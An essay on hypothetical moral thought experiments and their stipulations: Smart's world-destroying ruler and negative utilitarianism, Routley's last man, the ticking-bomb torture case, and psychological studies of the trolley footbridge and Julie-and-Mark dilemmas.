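One reply to the case of the ruler is that a negative utilitarian has tactical reasons to cooperate with people who want to live, because she will need their help to reduce suffering. This reply fails if the ruler needs nobody's help and dies with everyone else. Another reply is that people prepared to kill usually do harm, so a negative utilitarian should train herself never to consider killing. Knutsson rejects this as a defence of either negative or traditional utilitarianism. Even if it is best to have a character that would refuse to use the weapon, the theory would still imply that using it was right. He adds that presidents and dictators might be exceptions, because so much can depend on what they are prepared to do.

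### What the theory's defenders can still say

Once these replies are ruled out, a negative utilitarian can still accept that the ruler should use the weapon and argue that this isn't as terrible as it sounds. Knutsson points to how badly many humans and most animals fare, and to the torture that future people may suffer. David Pearce's version of the case rules out this reply too. In his version, the world has become a paradise, and the only remaining suffering may be mild and brief. Negative utilitarianism still implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone there should do so.

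Knutsson's remaining defence is that nothing of positive value would be lost, even in paradise. He believes experiences can be bad or neutral but never positive. When he examines his own, including those that followed major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would call positive. Stipulating a better weapon doesn't answer this defence, because it concerns what makes a life good. But most readers will probably find the defence harder to believe than the claim that the ruler would be doing wrong, and Knutsson admits he isn't sure what more he can say to people who disagree.

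Others change the theory. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, bases value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Weaker forms of negative utilitarianism give some weight to happiness but more to suffering. This may explain how Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist can endorse Smart's objection and still place themselves in "the negative utilitarian family", a self-description noted in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*.

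### Killing everyone and replacing them

Many of the people who use Smart's argument prefer traditional utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering. Knutsson replies that a parallel objection applies to their theory. Suppose someone can painlessly kill everybody and replace them with new beings whose lives contain more happiness, on balance, than ours would have. Traditional utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right, even if the gain is slight and the people killed already live in a paradise without suffering.

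The table uses invented figures to show what three theories imply about the same ruler.

| What the ruler does | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering | Same, with suffering counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Kills everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kills and replaces everyone | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

A negative utilitarian would kill everyone without replacing them, because that option has the least suffering. A traditional utilitarian would kill and replace everyone, and so would someone who holds the weaker view in the last column. If killing without replacement were impossible, the negative utilitarian would leave everyone alone, because replacing them would raise suffering from 40 to 100, but the traditional utilitarian would still kill and replace everyone.

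Knutsson claims that arguments of this kind are at least as persuasive against traditional utilitarianism as against negative utilitarianism, so they give nobody a reason to prefer the traditional theory. He isn't trying to prove negative utilitarianism. Someone who thinks killing violates a right can reject both theories, and he doesn't argue against doing so.

One way to resist the parallel is to say that nobody would ever face this choice. In *How do most utilitarians feel about replacement thought*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one practical answer is that the universe has billions of galaxies, so the new beings could leave one to us. The reply changes the scenario so that the leader of a totalitarian society has the technology to kill and replace everyone. Utilitarians therefore raise practical objections and then face revised scenarios, just as negative utilitarians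 do. Traditional utilitarians who reject practical objections to Smart's argument can't consistently use the galaxies objection themselves.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian would destroy the world only if they believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson objects that classical utilitarians add up happiness and misery over the whole future, so they could favor destroying the world even if the beings alive now aren't miserable. The total is also hard to estimate for animals. He cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. One gave chickens raised for meat a 3 and the other gave them −8. If they can't agree whether a chicken's life is worth living, a classical utilitarian can't be very confident about the total for all sentient life.

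Knutsson also argues that killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness, and compares the former to putting down an injured animal or shooting someone who is about to attack the public. These comparisons don't help him much, because the animal benefits from its death and the attacker is a threat, while most of the people the ruler would kill are neither suffering terribly nor threatening anyone.

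The parallel is weakest in what happens after the killing, which his paper mostly sets aside. The replacement leaves a universe of happy beings with a future, whereas Smart's weapon leaves nobody. Readers who object to killing have reason to treat the two cases alike, but those who care more about the lost future, as Parfit does, can consistently think Smart's case is much worse.

### Routley's last person

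In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley, later Richard Sylvan, published a case that also ends with no people, but he used it to ask whether destroying other living things is wrong. The last man alive after the collapse of the world system destroys every animal and plant he can, painlessly if you like. Routley was challenging a principle he thought was central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish if they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man seems to satisfy this principle, so if he acts wrongly, as Routley thinks, the principle is false.

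The stipulation that no human will follow him rules out every human interest in what he destroys, since nobody will ever need the timber, study the animals or miss the view. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, adds that the destruction could happen after the man's own death, so that he loses nothing either. The word "painlessly" rules out animal suffering. These stipulations test the view that other things matter only as far as they serve human interests, a view that Routley and Routley call "human chauvinism" in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979).

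A reader may still suspect that the man is simply vicious. Routley's second case replaces him with a large population who know that radiation has made them infertile. These last people kill all the wild animals, farm all the arable land and clear the remaining forests, perhaps to meet reasonable needs or to keep busy so that they worry less about extinction. When J. Baird Callicott retold the case in 1979, he made them act out of bitterness. Lamb points out that Routley had deliberately given them good motives, so Callicott's version brought back the explanation Routley had tried to exclude, that the people are vicious.

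The case is also more complicated than it needs to be, because a theory that counts the future happiness of animals can condemn killing them painlessly, even if no human ever benefits from them. The Ethics Centre's *Thought Experiment* (2021) describes a simpler comparison by the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. One virus kills all humans and animals, while another kills all the plants too. Warren thinks the second outcome is worse, though nobody is left to suffer from the loss of the plants.

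G. E. Moore had tried something similar in 1903. He imagined a beautiful world and a heap of filth, stipulated that nobody could ever see either, and judged that the beautiful world was still better. He later held instead that nothing is good unless somebody experiences something. Don Mannison, who read Routley's case as an appeal to intuition, asked what one could say to a person who didn't share the intuition. He argued that even if a survey found that most people condemn the last man, it wouldn't show that they were right.

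### Whether our judgement follows the rules

The philosopher Dale Jamieson doubts that readers of Routley's case ever really imagine a world without observers. According to the lecture notes *Jamieson on Intrinsic Value*, he argues that we experience the ruined world in our imagination and condemn the man's character because he has committed an astonishing act of vandalism. The notes also raise a difficulty for this explanation, since it is unclear why the act would count as vandalism if nothing he destroyed had any value.

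A similar suspicion applies to Smart's story, which has a ruler and a weapon. People learn to fear both in a world where killing hurts and leaves mourners, and reading the word "painlessly" may not remove that fear. Knutsson complains that critics encourage this fear with phrases such as Toby Ord's "even by violent means", which make the negative utilitarian look like a dangerous fanatic. But a reader who condemns the ruler may have accepted every stipulation and believe that killing people is wrong even when it spares them pain.

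Removing the killer from both stories would help separate these possibilities. Suppose a natural event is about to end all sentient life instantly and painlessly, and the ruler can stop it without giving anything up. A second event would kill everyone in the same way but replace them with happier beings. Someone who would stop both events cares about the people already alive in a way that neither theory allows for. Someone who would stop only the first is probably thinking of the lost future, and can reject negative utilitarianism without giving up traditional utilitarianism.

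## The hidden nuclear bomb and the captive who knows where it is

Government officials have often told a story in which they hold a captive who knows where a bomb is hidden but won't say, and they must decide whether to torture him. In January 2005 Tom Ridge, the outgoing US Secretary of Homeland Security, told the BBC that his government did not condone torture, but that in extreme circumstances, such as a nuclear threat, it "could happen". Scheppele's *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* cites this interview as an example of how the administration used the story.

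The bomb threatens only one city, but the case is still relevant to thought experiments about extinction. Critics of stipulated emergencies developed their objections most fully in response to it.

### Paris, with no time to evacuate

Henry Shue published a much-quoted early version in 1978, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Why Talk about Ticking Time-Bombs?* reproduces it. In it, a fanatic has hidden a nuclear device in the heart of Paris and would rather die than help anyone find it. There is no time to evacuate the people "or even the movable art treasures". The only hope is to torture him, find the device and deactivate it.

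Shue argued against torture in his article, objecting that torturers attack someone who can't defend himself, which even the rules of combat forbid. But he saw no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like this one, so he conceded the exception while arguing that torture should remain illegal.

In *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, McMahan recalls an earlier, less tidy version that Michael Walzer published in 1973. In it, a political leader authorises the torture of a captured rebel who "knows or probably knows" where several bombs are. The bombs are in apartment buildings around the city and will go off within twenty-four hours. Later writers replaced them with one nuclear bomb and dropped the "probably". McMahan says these changes made the case less realistic but more useful for moral reflection.

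Allhoff (2005), in *A Defense of Torture*, stipulates even more. The interrogators are certain that their captive is responsible for the bomb, that he knows how to stop it, and that only his confession will stop it. They are also certain that he will talk only under torture, and that he will then reveal the relevant details and nothing else, so he can't mislead them.

Some of these are worst-case stipulations about the threat, like those in the virus story. The bomb will explode, nobody can get away, and no bargain will tempt a man who is willing to die. The rest are best-case stipulations about the remedy, which guarantee that torture will work quickly and that the captive is the right person. The virus story needed no such guarantee, because a laboratory can be certain of not releasing a virus if it doesn't run the experiment.

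### What Shue took back

Shue (2006) withdrew his concession in *Torture in Dreamland*. He now thought the imaginary case misleads people in two ways. Idealization adds unrealistic features that help the argument for torture, such as a bomb that is certain to explode, and abstraction leaves out real features that hurt the argument.

Most of the assumptions in the Paris case are idealizations. Suppose six of them each hold independently with probability 0.7. Then all six hold with probability 0.7⁶, or about 12%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The last column of the table shows how many occasions out of 100 would satisfy each assumption and all those above it.

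| What the case assumes | How it can fail | Occasions left |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb is real and will go off | It is a hoax or a dud | 70 |
| The captive knows where it is | He is the wrong man, or his group never told him | 49 |
| Nothing short of torture will find it | A search or ordinary questioning would | 34 |
| Torture makes him talk in time | He holds out for a few hours | 24 |
| What he says is true | He sends the police to the wrong district | 17 |
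| The police can then disarm it | They can't reach it, or it has a second trigger | 12 |

In 51 of the 100 cases, either there is no bomb or the captive doesn't know where it is, so torturing him can't reveal the location. For all six assumptions to hold more often than not, each would have to be more than 89% likely.

In a real case, the assumptions wouldn't be independent. A captive can't know where a bomb is if there is no bomb. But the table is the same if 0.7 is the probability that each assumption holds given that all those above it hold.

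A real case came close to meeting these conditions, except that there was no nuclear bomb. *On the Ethics of Torture*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Uwe Steinhoff, finds him most persuasive when he discusses two German kidnappings in which the captured kidnapper wouldn't say where the victim was. In one, in 2002, the Frankfurt police official Wolfgang Daschner ordered a subordinate to threaten the kidnapper with severe pain. The police had the right man, and he told them where the boy was, but the boy was already dead.

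The 12% figure doesn't settle whether torture would be wrong. If a million people would otherwise die, a 12% chance of saving them would save 120,000 lives on average, and someone who only counts lives would still torture the captive. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, warns that similar challenges may arise even without the stipulated certainty. He also points out that anyone who uses force to defend others acts under some uncertainty. A police officer who shoots a gunman may be wrong about the danger, but few people conclude that the police may never shoot. The officer's uncertainty is usually smaller, though, and McMahan grants that the moral risk is generally much greater with torture.

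Abstraction is harder to quantify. The Paris case includes no stipulation that the torture will happen only once and have no further effects, but readers are likely to assume this. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's post lists what such cases leave out, including damage to institutions and the spread of torture to other situations.

The case also leaves out the preparation that torture would require. An interrogator needs experience to break a determined fanatic within hours, so a state that wants this option has to train interrogators and let them practise on other captives before there is a nuclear bomb to find. The single act of torture that seems tolerable in this case therefore depends on an organisation that would probably torture many other people.

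An author can correct an idealization by adding a probability to the story, but correcting this abstraction would take a much longer story about how the organisation recruits people, what it does between emergencies, and who can stop it.

### What Luban thinks the story is for

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), the legal philosopher David Luban is more concerned with how the story changes a debate than with whether its details are realistic. He calls such stories an intellectual fraud. The section on them in his later book, *Torture, Power, and Law*, is titled "The ticking bomb as moral fantasy and moral fraud".

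His objection begins with someone who has never regarded torture as an option. After hearing the story, she admits that she would allow it just this once. Reasonable people can now discuss torture, and they turn to how much must be at stake. Scheppele describes the same step, in which the story has "wedged us into the position" of admitting that torture is sometimes legitimate. If saving a million lives justifies it, someone will ask whether saving two hundred does too.

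Officials then use the answer to design institutions. The desperate official in the story makes a one-time decision, but a government that allows torture has to create a standing practice, with trained interrogators and lawyers who decide how far the interrogators may go. Alan Dershowitz used a version of the story in 2002 when he proposed that judges should issue warrants for torture. To evaluate that proposal, one would need to know how often judges would approve the torture of someone who doesn't know where the bomb is. The story provides no evidence about this because it stipulates that the captive knows.

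The history gives Luban's account some support. Scheppele quotes an argument by General Albano Harguindeguy, one of the chief perpetrators of Argentina's "dirty war", in which the military regime tortured its opponents. He imagined a bomb that would kill two hundred Argentines in an apartment building within ten or twenty minutes. She also reports that nearly everyone who uses the story justifies torture in some cases. The only exception she knew of was the American lawyer Charles Black, who used it in 1961.

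But people who already favour torture have a reason to tell the story, so her list doesn't show that the story changes minds. She also cites a January 2005 poll in which large majorities of Americans still rejected torture, more than three years after the September 2001 attacks made the story popular.

US policy changed partly through a narrow legal definition of torture. A 1994 statute made it a crime for officials to torture people abroad, but left out cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. After the attacks, Scheppele writes, the Bush administration's lawyers classified only a few practices as torture and the rest as something else. Lawyers could have made that argument without mentioning a bomb, though the story may have helped officials defend the result. The history is therefore better evidence for Luban's claim about how people use the case than for any claim about how much the case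 influenced policy. Luban's criticism of warrants doesn't depend on the history, because a judgement about one decision made under certainty can't show how an institution would behave under uncertainty.

### Refuting a principle without recommending a policy

The critics often argue that real torture is never permissible because real situations never meet the case's conditions. Allhoff replies that this treats the conditions as necessary, when he offers them only as sufficient. The case supports the claim that torture is permissible if all the conditions are met, but it doesn't establish whether torture is permissible when some of them are not.

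Allhoff uses the statement to test moral theories. On his reading, Immanuel Kant's theory forbids treating anyone merely as a means to an end the person doesn't share, whatever the consequences, so it forbids torturing the captive. If torturing the captive is permissible, the theory is false. Allhoff argues that the main rival theories could all allow torture in some idealized case. When a utilitarian worries about side effects, such as a rise in terrorism, Allhoff stipulates that they don't occur.

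The same move is legitimate against a universal claim, which has to hold in unlikely cases too, though it would be indefensible in an argument for a law. Someone who thinks torture is always wrong can still disagree about the answer. Allhoff writes that he finds such people hopelessly implausible and can only throw up his hands. As with Smart's ruler, the stipulations can't settle the judgement for Scheppele. She believes torture is always wrong because of the dignity we owe even to terrorists, so the argument gives her no independent reason to change her mind.

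McMahan opposes legalizing torture, but he thinks the bomb case is a respectable tool and no stranger than the trolley problem. He also offers a case without a bomb, in which a government agent on a tiny island is torturing a captured rebel with a device that causes agony at a distance without injuring the body. The rebel's friends on the mainland need an hour to fetch a boat, but they have rifles and a similar device. They can let the torture continue, kill the agent, or disable him with pain until they arrive.

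Most people would allow the friends to kill the agent if nothing else would stop him. An hour of agony would be less bad for him than death, so McMahan concludes that they should use the device. Only one innocent person is at stake, and the friends don't want any information. An absolute ban on torture would therefore face a counterexample even without ticking-bomb cases. A defender of the ban could deny that disabling an attacker with pain counts as torture, but the friends are doing much the same thing to the agent that he is doing to the rebel.

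The apartheid government's security forces tortured the South African jurist Albie Sachs. He later told a conference on torture that it would be "horrific" to discuss the subject through imaginary situations. He said that in 99.9% of cases there is no ticking bomb nearby. McMahan thinks Sachs's account of his own torture is moving because Sachs was innocent and the regime was unjust. McMahan also thinks a novelist could produce the same effect with an invented victim.

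Yet McMahan agrees with Sachs about the law. Governments have almost always tortured innocent people for unjust ends, and would use any legal exception as an excuse to continue. So he wants the law to prohibit involuntary torture without exception, even though this would forbid a few acts that are morally permissible. He doubts that the ban would lead to a city's destruction, because officials facing a real ticking bomb would be unlikely to consult the law first.

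McMahan's position shows that one can answer yes to the Paris case and still reject every proposal to legalise torture. Allhoff separates the two questions less carefully. After insisting that nothing about less idealized situations follows from the case, he says that his paper "paves the way" for justifying real torture. But the paper removes only Kantian objections, and Shue's worry about institutions isn't one of them.

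In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post, Allhoff sets out two ways to connect the case with reality. One is to find exceptional circumstances that meet the stipulations, and the other is to use the judgement about the ideal case to support judgements about less ideal ones. For the second, he would have to explain how the answer changes as each assumption weakens. Until someone explains that, Shue and Luban are right that the case supports no policy.

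Critics of the case have a weaker argument against discussing it at all. McMahan notes that soldiers or police may one day hold someone they reasonably believe to be guilty of terrorism, and may want moral guidance about whether to break the law. Telling them that the question is improper wouldn't help. Still, Luban's concern about public debate is a good reason for an author to say plainly, whenever she uses the story, that it can't justify a standing practice.

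### When everyone is at stake

The pattern also appears outside discussions of torture. Gelman (2006), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, a short post recommending Luban's essay of the same name, recalls the debate about whether governments should have access to encryption keys. Officials kept asking what would happen if someone kidnapped a little girl and encryption prevented the police from saving her. Almost anyone would unlock one message to save a child, but the officials wanted the power to unlock everybody's messages.

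An author can also raise the stakes from a child to the whole of humanity. In Richard Posner's version, which Scheppele quotes, a terrorist has a suitcase full of devices for spraying smallpox. Allhoff points out that he can stipulate millions or even billions of deaths. He also notes that Robert Nozick, who thought rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good, expressed reservations about applying these limits to "cases of catastrophic moral horror". If such an exception exists, extinction would seem to qualify.

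Raising the stakes changes the argument for torturing the captive. McMahan thinks the best reason for doing so is the captive's own guilt. By planting the bomb and refusing to help, the captive has made it unavoidable that either he or innocent people will suffer, and it is fairer that he should. McMahan tests this by replacing the city with one innocent person, whom the captive has ordered his men to torture. He thinks it could still be permissible to torture the captive, even more severely than his men would torture their victim, and that judgement can't rest on the number of people saved.

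He then considers torturing the captive's small child to make the captive talk. He thinks this would be clearly wrong if the only justification were less suffering overall, but he reports that most people would accept it if the stakes were high enough. When a threat to all humanity is supposed to justify preventive war or global surveillance, most of the people who would be harmed resemble the child more than the captive. The Paris case gives such measures less support than it seems to, because they can be justified only by the number of lives at stake.

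With eight billion lives at stake, the expected benefit of a measure can outweigh almost any doubt about whether it will work. A measure with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing everyone's death would save 8,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. Someone who reasons this way can admit that the story is idealized and still demand the extreme measure.

The same person can't so easily ignore what the story leaves out. Suppose a preventive war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting human extinction, but a 1 in 500 chance of causing it by escalating. The war then adds a net 1 in 1,000 to the risk of extinction. Making the future more valuable makes the war look worse, because the same future is at stake on both sides. A story in which the war is certain to succeed leaves out the second probability. McMahan suggests the law may have reason to forbid preventive war even if such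 a war is occasionally permissible, because in practice it is much more likely to be wrong.

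## The footbridge case and whether readers accept the rules

The arguments so far depend on readers being able to judge a situation by its stipulated facts even when they expect something else to happen. Psychologists have tested this mostly with the footbridge case, a version of the trolley problem by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A bystander on a footbridge can save the five workmen only by pushing a heavy man onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley and he will die. Most people would turn a switch to send the trolley towards one person instead of five, but most would not push the man.

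Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted 65 original studies in the behavioural sciences that used trolley problems between 2000 and 2012. The footbridge version is a good test of whether people accept stipulations because it needs so many unlikely ones. Some set up the worst case, in which the five workmen can't get away and nothing else will save them. Another guarantees that the push will work, just as the Paris case guarantees that torture will find the bomb.

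The usual interpretation of people's answers depends on the guarantee that the man's body will stop the trolley. Both versions exchange one life for five, so people who accept the switch and reject the push seem to be following a moral principle, perhaps that we may not use a person as a means to save others. But if they privately doubt that a man can stop a trolley, they don't see the two versions as the same exchange.

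### Doubts about the push

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, measured these doubts. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one version of the footbridge case. In the standard version, a bystander called Joe can push a workman wearing a heavy backpack. A note rules out two alternatives that readers often suggest, because Joe is too light to stop the trolley by jumping himself and there is no time to take off the backpack.

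The researchers told participants that the story might be unrealistic and asked them to suspend disbelief. Of 664 people, 31 said they couldn't or wouldn't, and the researchers excluded their answers.

The others rated how acceptable Joe's action was, then estimated the chances that in real life it would turn out as described, worse or better. Participants who thought a worse result more likely tended to rate the action as less acceptable, even though all had passed the check on suspending disbelief. Greene and colleagues call this "unconscious realism", the tendency to replace a story's unrealistic assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. The relationship was stronger in a second experiment, in which 366 other people judged different trolley cases.

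It is only a correlation, and Greene and colleagues point out that some participants may have disliked the action first and then decided it wouldn't work. The report of the first experiment mentions 620 participants, but the four groups it describes add up to 468.

Doubt didn't fully explain participants' judgments, either. In two versions Joe pushed the man, with either his hands or a pole, and in the other two he dropped the man through a trap door with a switch that was either close by or further away. Using a pole instead of his hands made no significant difference, and neither did the distance of the switch. But participants thought it was worse to push the man with the pole than to drop him with the nearby switch, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' estimates of what would happen. Bauman and colleagues aren't sure that this kind of adjustment removes all of the influence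 of disbelief. People may not know why they answered as they did, and they may be too polite to tell a researcher that the story is absurd.

Later work found more direct evidence of the same substitution. *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) summarises seven studies with 968 participants. Even when participants were told explicitly what an action would lead to, they used their own estimates of how likely that outcome was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. The journal article, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), suggests that intention may matter to people partly because it changes how likely an outcome seems.

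In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song compared a dilemma resembling the switch case with one resembling the footbridge case. In two experiments, participants gave the outcomes different probabilities in the two dilemmas, and those probabilities were associated with their choices. People may therefore respond differently to turning the switch and pushing the man partly because they don't accept the author's account of what would happen. In an earlier version of the paper on realism, Bauman, McGraw and Warren (2012) criticize trolley cases for usually differing from one another in several ways at once, and the expected chance of success appears to be one of them.

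In a related study, *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019), Anita Körner and colleagues found that people were more inclined to follow the rule against killing when a dilemma was implausible.

### When a doubt changes the answer

It is unclear why doubt about whether the push will work should matter so much. If the push works with probability p, the expected number of deaths from pushing is 1 + 5(1 − p), because the man dies whether or not it works and the five die too if it fails. Doing nothing leads to five deaths, so someone who only wants to minimise deaths should push whenever p is above 20%. At 50%, pushing leads to 3.5 deaths on average.

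But most people don't only count deaths. Suppose a reader thinks that a death Joe causes is w times as bad as a death he fails to prevent. Pushing then does w + 5(1 − p) units of harm, compared with 5 units from doing nothing, so the reader should accept the push only if w is less than 5p. The table applies this rule to three invented readers.

| How much worse it is to cause a death (w) | Harm from pushing if it is certain to work | Harm from pushing if it works half the time | Harm from doing nothing |
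|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 5 |

The first reader would push and the third would not, whether or not they believe the story. The second would push if she believed it, but she will refuse if she privately thinks the push has only an even chance of working. An experimenter who sees only the answers will then group her with the third reader and may conclude that both reject killing one person to save five.

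Suppose a participant refuses to push the man off the footbridge because she doesn't believe his body would stop the trolley, though her moral view would permit the push if it did. To find this out, the experimenter has to ask what she expected to happen.

### The students who stopped giving reasons

People can also talk as if they accept a stipulation while still disbelieving it. The best evidence comes from Haidt's story about a brother and sister who sleep together once and come to no harm. In his interviews with 31 students, 80% objected at first and 68% still objected at the end, after the interviewer had reminded them of everything that made the act harmless. Haidt concluded that they were "morally dumbfounded", meaning that they kept a judgement they had no reasons for.

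Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had a good reason: they didn't believe the story. The researchers asked 24 undergraduates to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer averaged 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them averaged 20.

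The researchers then interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 said that what the siblings did was not OK. An interviewer playing devil's advocate told 19 of these that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of them changed their minds, but after this reminder the average number of reasons that objectors chose from a list of possible harms fell from two to 0.3. Fifteen of the 21 also endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that it was wrong.

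When the interviewer went on to ask whether the students could believe that nobody would suffer bad consequences, all 21 who had objected said no. Only two of them could believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed, compared with six of the seven who hadn't objected. Anyone who had stopped the interview before these questions would have agreed with Haidt.

Seventeen students had given answers that conflicted in this way. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, all of them agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would occur. Repeating the stipulation had hardly changed their beliefs, even though it had led them to withdraw their reasons.

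In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who condemned the siblings without having a reason. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it does harm. Four of those 14 had condemned the siblings. After interviews, only one still condemned them and could not resolve the conflict in his answers.

These samples are small and consist entirely of students. The students may also have expected harm because they already thought the siblings had done wrong, rather than the other way round. Royzman and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the disbelief.

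Some objectors reasoned that the siblings could have been hurt, which the stipulation didn't address. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still been reckless. An author who wants to exclude risk has to stipulate what the characters knew when they acted, as well as what happened afterwards. Greene and colleagues tried to do this by writing that Joe "understands what is going on", but readers may still doubt that anyone could be sure of a trolley's momentum within a few seconds.

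### Laughter and real choices

Bauman and colleagues think that trolley problems have further faults as psychological experiments, even if participants try to accept the conditions. They wanted to know whether people take the cases seriously. Among 84 undergraduates who read one of two cases, 63% of those given the footbridge case found it at least a little humorous, compared with 33% of those given the switch case. This is an odd reaction to a violent death, and people who are amused may have stopped thinking about the moral problem.

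Another 223 people rated several scenarios for realism on a seven-point scale. The footbridge case averaged 3.5 and the switch case 3.9, while short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage averaged 6.5 and 6.4. These comparisons favour the critics, since people actually argue about abortion and gay marriage. The Heinz dilemma, an older invented case in which a man considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, is a fairer comparison, and it averaged 4.8.

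A smaller survey asked 48 people how comfortable they would be with a friend, colleague or doctor who disagreed with them about the trolley cases. In real moral disputes, people with stronger convictions usually want more distance from those who disagree. In this survey, that pattern appeared only among participants who found the cases relatively realistic. The others seem to have treated the cases more like a puzzle than a moral dispute.

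The psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues compared imagined choices with apparently real ones in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants had to either give one mouse an electric shock or let five other mice receive it. They didn't know the shocks were fake. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who thought it was real. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas also didn't predict what they did with the mice.

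This is strong evidence against using hypothetical answers to forecast behaviour, at least in cases like this one. It is weaker evidence that people disbelieve the hypothetical, because a live animal and time pressure can change a decision even for someone who fully accepted the imagined case. It also does not settle which group chose correctly. A philosopher who asks whether Joe may push the man wants to know what would be right, and people under pressure sometimes do things they later think were wrong.

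Bauman and colleagues would keep using dilemmas, and they recommend testing the same trade-offs in situations that people really face, such as deciding which patients get a scarce treatment. Psychologists can easily make that change, but human extinction has no everyday version that an author could use instead.

### From five workmen to everyone

The experiments give good evidence that some answers reflect disbelief rather than a moral principle, but much less evidence about worst-case stipulations. Greene and colleagues asked participants about the results of Joe's action, but not whether the five workmen would certainly die if he did nothing. Participants who thought the action might turn out better than described didn't give significantly different ratings in either experiment, although the three estimates probably overlapped too much for the analysis to separate their effects. In the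 sibling story, readers rejected a promise that everything would be fine, whereas under a worst-case stipulation they have to accept that things will go as badly as possible.

Readers also seem to resist worst-case stipulations. Bauman and colleagues report that students often ask whether the workmen really have nowhere to go and why there are no other safety mechanisms. But this is an impression from teaching, and nobody counted the students or checked whether their doubts changed their answers.

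The harms in these experiments are also small. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, note that much research on moral judgement concerns trade-offs between one life and five. Disbelief might be stronger when an author stipulates that eight billion people die, because readers can think of many places where somebody might survive. It might instead be weaker, because readers have experience of pushing heavy objects but none of extinction, so they have less reason to doubt the author. The surveys about Parfit's war used catastrophes on that scale, but they give only indirect evidence about what participants privately expected.

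The footbridge experiments suggest a simple precaution. After asking whether the laboratory should risk releasing its virus, a researcher could ask readers how likely they think anyone would be to survive a release. If a reader says one in three, and assumes that any survivors would recover fully, she has judged an expected loss of only two-thirds of the future that the author meant to put at stake.

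### Hare on intuitions and ordinary life

Readers might accept every stipulation and still react in a way that makes little sense under those conditions. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Bauman and colleagues list among the critics of trolley problems, gave an explanation in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He argued that our moral intuitions come from upbringing and experience, which prepare us for the situations we are likely to meet. In those situations we are often rushed, ignorant and tempted to make excuses for ourselves, so it helps to have simple principles and to feel bad about breaking them.

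On this account, a strong aversion to pushing people off bridges is well worth having, because almost anyone who claims to have a good reason to do it is mistaken or lying. The aversion persists even when an author stipulates that the push will save five lives. A reader's horror may therefore reflect a good moral upbringing without showing that the push would be wrong in the story.

Disbelief and Hare's problem call for different remedies. If a reader doubts that the man's body will stop the trolley, the author can ask about her doubts or invent a more convincing mechanism. Neither will help if she is certain that the push would work but her aversion doesn't respond to that fact.

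Hare distinguished everyday intuitive thinking from what he called critical thinking, in which we work out what to do from the facts and everyone's preferences, and decide which intuitions are worth having. He allowed any possible case in critical thinking, however fantastic, but he thought people had to reason about it rather than just report their reactions.

A learned aversion to shoving people would explain one of Greene and colleagues' results. Participants judged it worse to kill a man with a pole than with a trap door, a principle hardly anyone would defend. But a simple reflex against shoving would not explain their response to another version, in which Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and, as a foreseen side effect, knocks off a man who is in his way. Participants thought this about as acceptable as diverting the trolley by remote control, although Joe knocked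 the man off with his own body. Muscular force made an action seem worse only when Joe harmed the man as a means to his goal, and many philosophers think the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect matters.

Hare's explanation is also rather convenient for him as a utilitarian, because his critics often relied on intuitions about fantastic cases in which utilitarianism requires something dreadful. If upbringing explains all such intuitions, no case of this kind can count against the theory, and Smart's objection to the negative utilitarian ruler would fail too. A critic can reply that the origin of a belief doesn't make it false, and that a prohibition on killing might be correct in unusual cases as well as useful in ordinary ones. Hare then needs an independent argument for utilitarianism. He thought he had one, but the footbridge case can't provide it.

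### In defence of fanciful examples

In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) argue that critics of imaginary cases blame their strangeness for faults that any example can have. They defend such cases as part of wide reflective equilibrium, a method in which people revise their general principles or their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. On their account, an example helps if most of its intended readers can reach a definite judgement about it, they still trust that judgement after some reflection, and the judgement really conflicts with the belief the author wants to challenge.

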